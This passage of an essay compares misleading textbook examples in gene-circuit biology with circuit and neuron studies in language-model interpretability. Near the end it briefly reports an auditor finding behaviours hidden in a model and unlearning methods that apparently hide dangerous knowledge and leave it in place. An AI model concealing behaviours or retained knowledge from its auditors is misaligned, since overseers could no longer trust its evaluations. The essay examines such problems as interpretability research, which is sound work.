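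The circuit worked, but only about 40% of the cells seemed to oscillate, and they did so irregularly. Sixteen years later, Potvin-Trottier, Lord and colleagues (2016) investigated why in *Synchronous long-term oscillations in a synthetic gene circuit*. They trapped cells in narrow channels, where fresh medium washed away the newborn cells, and followed them for hundreds of generations. They then made several changes to the circuit, two of which involved the reporter, a fluorescent protein that shows when one of the genes is active. The reporter's gene was on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome, and each cell had many copies of this plasmid.

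| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Observe the original circuit in the new device | All cells oscillate, with a period of about 2.4 generations |
| Move the reporter gene onto the repressilator's own plasmid | Variation in the height of the peaks falls from 78% to 36% |
| Remove the interference from the reporter's destruction tag | Period of about 5.7 generations, and much more regular |
| Stop the cell from destroying the repressors | All cells still oscillate, with a period of about 10 generations, but timing improves only slightly |
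| Also add extra binding sites for TetR | Period of about 14 generations, and about 18 cycles before a cell drifts by half a period |

The first row means that the 40% figure partly reflected the limits of the original imaging, and the design was sounder than it had looked. The tagged reporter proteins used to observe the circuit caused much of the remaining irregularity by affecting how fast the cell destroyed the repressors.

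The last row corrects a problem that the simple model could not represent, because it treated protein levels as smooth quantities. A cell contains whole molecules, and they disappear at random. Suppose that a repressor falls from $N$ molecules until just fewer than $T$ are left, at which point the gene it controls switches on. Measured in average lifetimes of one molecule, the time this takes has

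$$\text{mean} = \sum_{i=T}^{N}\frac{1}{i}, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_{i=T}^{N}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

In an invented example where $N$ is 1,000 and the gene stays off until the last molecule has gone, the average wait is 7.5 lifetimes, with a standard deviation of 1.3, or 17% of the average. If the gene instead switches on when fewer than 50 molecules are left, the average wait is 3.0 lifetimes and the standard deviation is 0.14, or less than 5%. Most of the uncertainty in the first case comes from waiting for the last few molecules.

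TetR had a low threshold, and the phase in which it ran out took up 27% of the cycle but contributed 44% of the variance in timing. The added binding sites raised the threshold by binding the last TetR molecules. The original reporter plasmid already carried such sites, so it had been making the oscillator more regular as well as disturbing it.

The model was therefore good enough to build an oscillator with, but a poor guide to improving one. An engineer who relied on it would have kept the tags that mark the repressors for destruction, since longer-lived proteins should make oscillation harder. Yet the version without destruction oscillated in every cell, and the most accurate clock was based on it. Potvin-Trottier and colleagues found that the circuit builds up each protein and then dilutes it away, instead of following the smooth waves the model describes. This makes the model's conditions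 "less relevant". The builders had not meant the model as a precise description, however, and when they simulated a random version of it, the cycles were irregular.

The host cell limits how large a synthetic circuit can be. *The Moore's Law of Synthetic Gene Circuits* puts the largest synthetic circuit in a single strain at 13 genes after 25 years. A 63-regulator circuit from 2020 had to be spread over seven strains. Every added gene competes with the cell's own genes for the machinery that makes proteins, and only about 10 to 20% of a bacterium's capacity is available for foreign genes. An overloaded cell grows differently, which changes how the circuit behaves. Textbook diagrams omit these effects. This is reasonable for the lac operon, because natural selection has already fitted it to its cell, but an engineer who uses the same diagram as a parts list can't assume that the new circuit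 will suit its cell.

So the second premise holds, but the damage was limited. The engineers built working circuits from simplified accounts and went wrong mainly when they tried to make the circuits accurate or large.

### How neural exemplars spread

The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Wang and colleagues chose IOI partly because a simple rule solves it. That is a good reason to start with IOI, but it doesn't suggest that other behaviours will look similar. Later summaries left out the circuit's awkward parts, and other researchers used its list of heads as ground truth. Induction heads have also become a standard example. Barez and colleagues use them as the case study in three chapters of their survey, on extracting features, on circuits and on how models learn. Any survey needs a running example, but a reader who sees the same one three times may conclude that it is typical.

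The errors about IOI arose in later summaries, but another neural exemplar may have been wrong from the start, as the textbook account of glucose was. If so, it made networks look too messy rather than too tidy. The 2020 essay *Zoom In* described a circuit in an image-recognition network in which a car detector seemed to spread into several neurons that detect dogs. The circuit illustrated superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. If this explanation is right, researchers can't read the neurons directly. Many have therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts first.

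Nick Cammarata, who found the car circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now thinks they misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata explains that the original reading requires later neurons to recover the car from the combination of dog neurons, and that none do. Cammarata knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. If this is correct, a single example helped send much of a field towards more complicated methods, although it was not the only evidence, since researchers had also found many neurons they could not interpret.

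This supports the premise about how exemplars spread, but it changes the warning, because a worked example can mislead in either direction. This happened with lambda, when the 2005 review that corrected the textbook account of Cro went too far the other way.

### What cells and networks do not share

Networks have the features that caused trouble in biology. GPT-2 small has backup heads, the circuits for a task can change with the prompts, and some parts matter to almost every task. But some of the mistakes biologists made came from experimental limits that don't apply to networks.

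A biologist can overlook a part because nobody knows it exists, but the list of parts in a neural network is complete from the start. Olah counts access to all the weights as one of interpretability's advantages over neuroscience. A researcher can also ablate a head, restore it and run the same prompt again in exactly the same state. That procedure involves nothing like the chloramphenicol that hid the feedback in the lac operon, or the heat treatment that made *cro* look unimportant. Saving an activation also leaves the computation unchanged, whereas the repressilator's reporter altered the behavior of the circuit it was measuring.

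Even with complete access, though, a researcher has to decide what to look at. Wang and colleagues could see every MLP block in GPT-2 small and still had to leave the blocks for later work. Some choices of method also affect results much as a bad reagent would. Replacing the activations of the removed parts with zeros can break a circuit that works when those parts have ordinary values.

Corrections have come faster for neural networks than they did in biology. Biologists linked cAMP to glucose in 1968, and Inada and colleagues published their evidence against the textbook account in 1996. The IOI and induction head papers both appeared in 2022. Within about four years, other researchers had measured which of the model's errors the IOI circuit misses and shown that heads other than induction heads matter more for few-shot learning in larger models.

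This comparison makes the younger field look better than it should, because we can count only the corrections that have already happened. A mistake that takes 28 years to find could not yet have come to light in a circuit that researchers described in 2022. Corrections also don't always reach people who rely on summaries. A 2026 review still describes the IOI circuit in three steps, just as a 2024 article still explains glucose's effect by cAMP alone.

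Two other differences make the problem worse for networks. The first is that the models being studied change quickly. An experiment on *E. coli* in 1996 could correct an account from the 1960s because the bacterium had hardly changed. The largest models researchers now study have thousands of times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and Sun and Toneva's results suggest that even models of similar size from different families may do IOI differently. Thoroughly correcting the account of the IOI circuit may therefore teach us little about the models people use.

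Second, interpretability researchers have not agreed on what makes a circuit correct. Geneticists argue about mechanisms, but they broadly accept that an account should predict what mutants do. Barez and colleagues describe the standards of interpretability as "still evolving" and propose a common framework for evaluating its claims. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that the problem is more basic. The writer had hoped to explain how training selects some circuits over others and to settle later where one circuit ends and the next begins. That question had seemed a detail, but it turned out to be the main source of confusion because the theory's predictions depended on the answer.

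### Neurons with one main job

The best recent evidence for optimism concerns single neurons in MLP blocks. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and better models, and warns that the exact share depends on what counts as one job and on the threshold below which activations are ignored.

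Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the same company, Goodfire, then tested neurons more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The team also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. When that model simulated the neuron's activity word by word, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The team still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

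Work at Anthropic suggests the same conclusion using a different measurement. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

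These results weaken one reason for expecting networks to be too tangled to understand, but they provide much less evidence about whether the accounts of particular circuits are right. Biologists knew what CRP, the permease and the repressor each do, but the textbook explanation of glucose's effect was still wrong about how they work together. Shone and Dunlap also found that a single fact usually depends on a large group of neurons, so changing only a few rarely produces a wrong answer. Most neurons in the group represent something related to the fact, so people can still interpret the mechanism, but it has many parts, which may compensate for one another.

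Their number also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number of pairs that might interact therefore rose from about 98 million to about 41 billion. The post does not test Cammarata's figure of 90%, but that test is planned next.

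The exemplar circuits also consist mostly of attention heads, which the neuron studies do not cover. Heads communicate through the residual stream, where Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition even though the neurons may have none. The signals that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers could therefore be hard to interpret even in a model whose neurons are all easy to interpret.

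Better evidence about circuits comes from November 2025 work by the research organisation Transluce, which inneratom-ai credits with showing that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful. This makes small, readable circuits more plausible, but it doesn't show that such a circuit is the only one that passes, or that it would hold on different prompts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a related concern by comparing Goodfire's results with one of the field's original aims, anticipating harmful behaviour that nobody has yet seen. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may not predict it in the unusual situations that matter most for that aim.

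### What researchers could do differently

One response is to keep teaching with exemplars, since students need worked examples, but always state their scope. A summary of IOI could easily add that the circuit comes from one small model on one kind of sentence, and that it failed its hardest test. Stating the scope would have prevented the clearest distortion in the neural cases, which was presenting the three-step version as the full circuit. It would also have stopped readers from extending the early results on induction heads to few-shot learning in large models. Olsson and colleagues had already given this warning, and later accounts only had to repeat it.

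A scope statement can include only the limits that someone has noticed. Writing one would not have exposed the mistake about glucose, because the people who taught the cAMP explanation believed it covered lactose and glucose in ordinary *E. coli*. Similarly, Wang and colleagues would not have thought to exclude sentences about keys.

Researchers could also report the whole family of circuits that pass the same tests, and what those circuits share, instead of a single circuit. This is the natural response to Mahale's finding that different defensible settings lead to very different circuits for IOI. Reporting the family would have exposed the assumption behind the answer key, that there is one correct list of heads and any method that finds other parts is wrong. In biology, listing every known route from glucose to the operon, with the size of each effect, would have shown readers that cAMP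 accounts for little of the several-hundredfold repression.

Deciding what belongs in the family is difficult. A search can construct a subgraph that passes a test even though the intact model does not work that way. The chain through head 10.7 is probably an example. Listing every subgraph that passes could make a network look more redundant than it is. Researchers would need to test each one in the full model before treating it as a real alternative.

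The most demanding response is to judge explanations by what people can predict and do with them. Tigges and colleagues test neuron descriptions this way, since a vague or mistaken description should predict badly however convincing it sounds. This standard would have revealed the mistake about glucose if someone had asked early on what happens in a mutant without the repressor. It would also have exposed the flaw in choosing short-lived proteins on the basis of the repressilator model, once someone removed the degradation tags.

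Practical use is becoming a larger part of the field's work. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks into parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. If an explanation is wrong in this kind of work, someone may notice the consequences.

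Neurons have done fairly well by this standard. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model.

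But an explanation can make many correct predictions and still be wrong. The AND gate gives the correct output for all four ordinary combinations of lactose and glucose, and the repressilator oscillated even though its designers' model left out much of what controlled its timing. Shone and Dunlap found a similar problem with "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Models trained this way do worse on questions about cyberattacks, as they should if the knowledge is gone. But when Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons, they found that most of the methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead. Useful predictions are those that differ between rival explanations, so researchers have to think of a rival explanation before they can test it.
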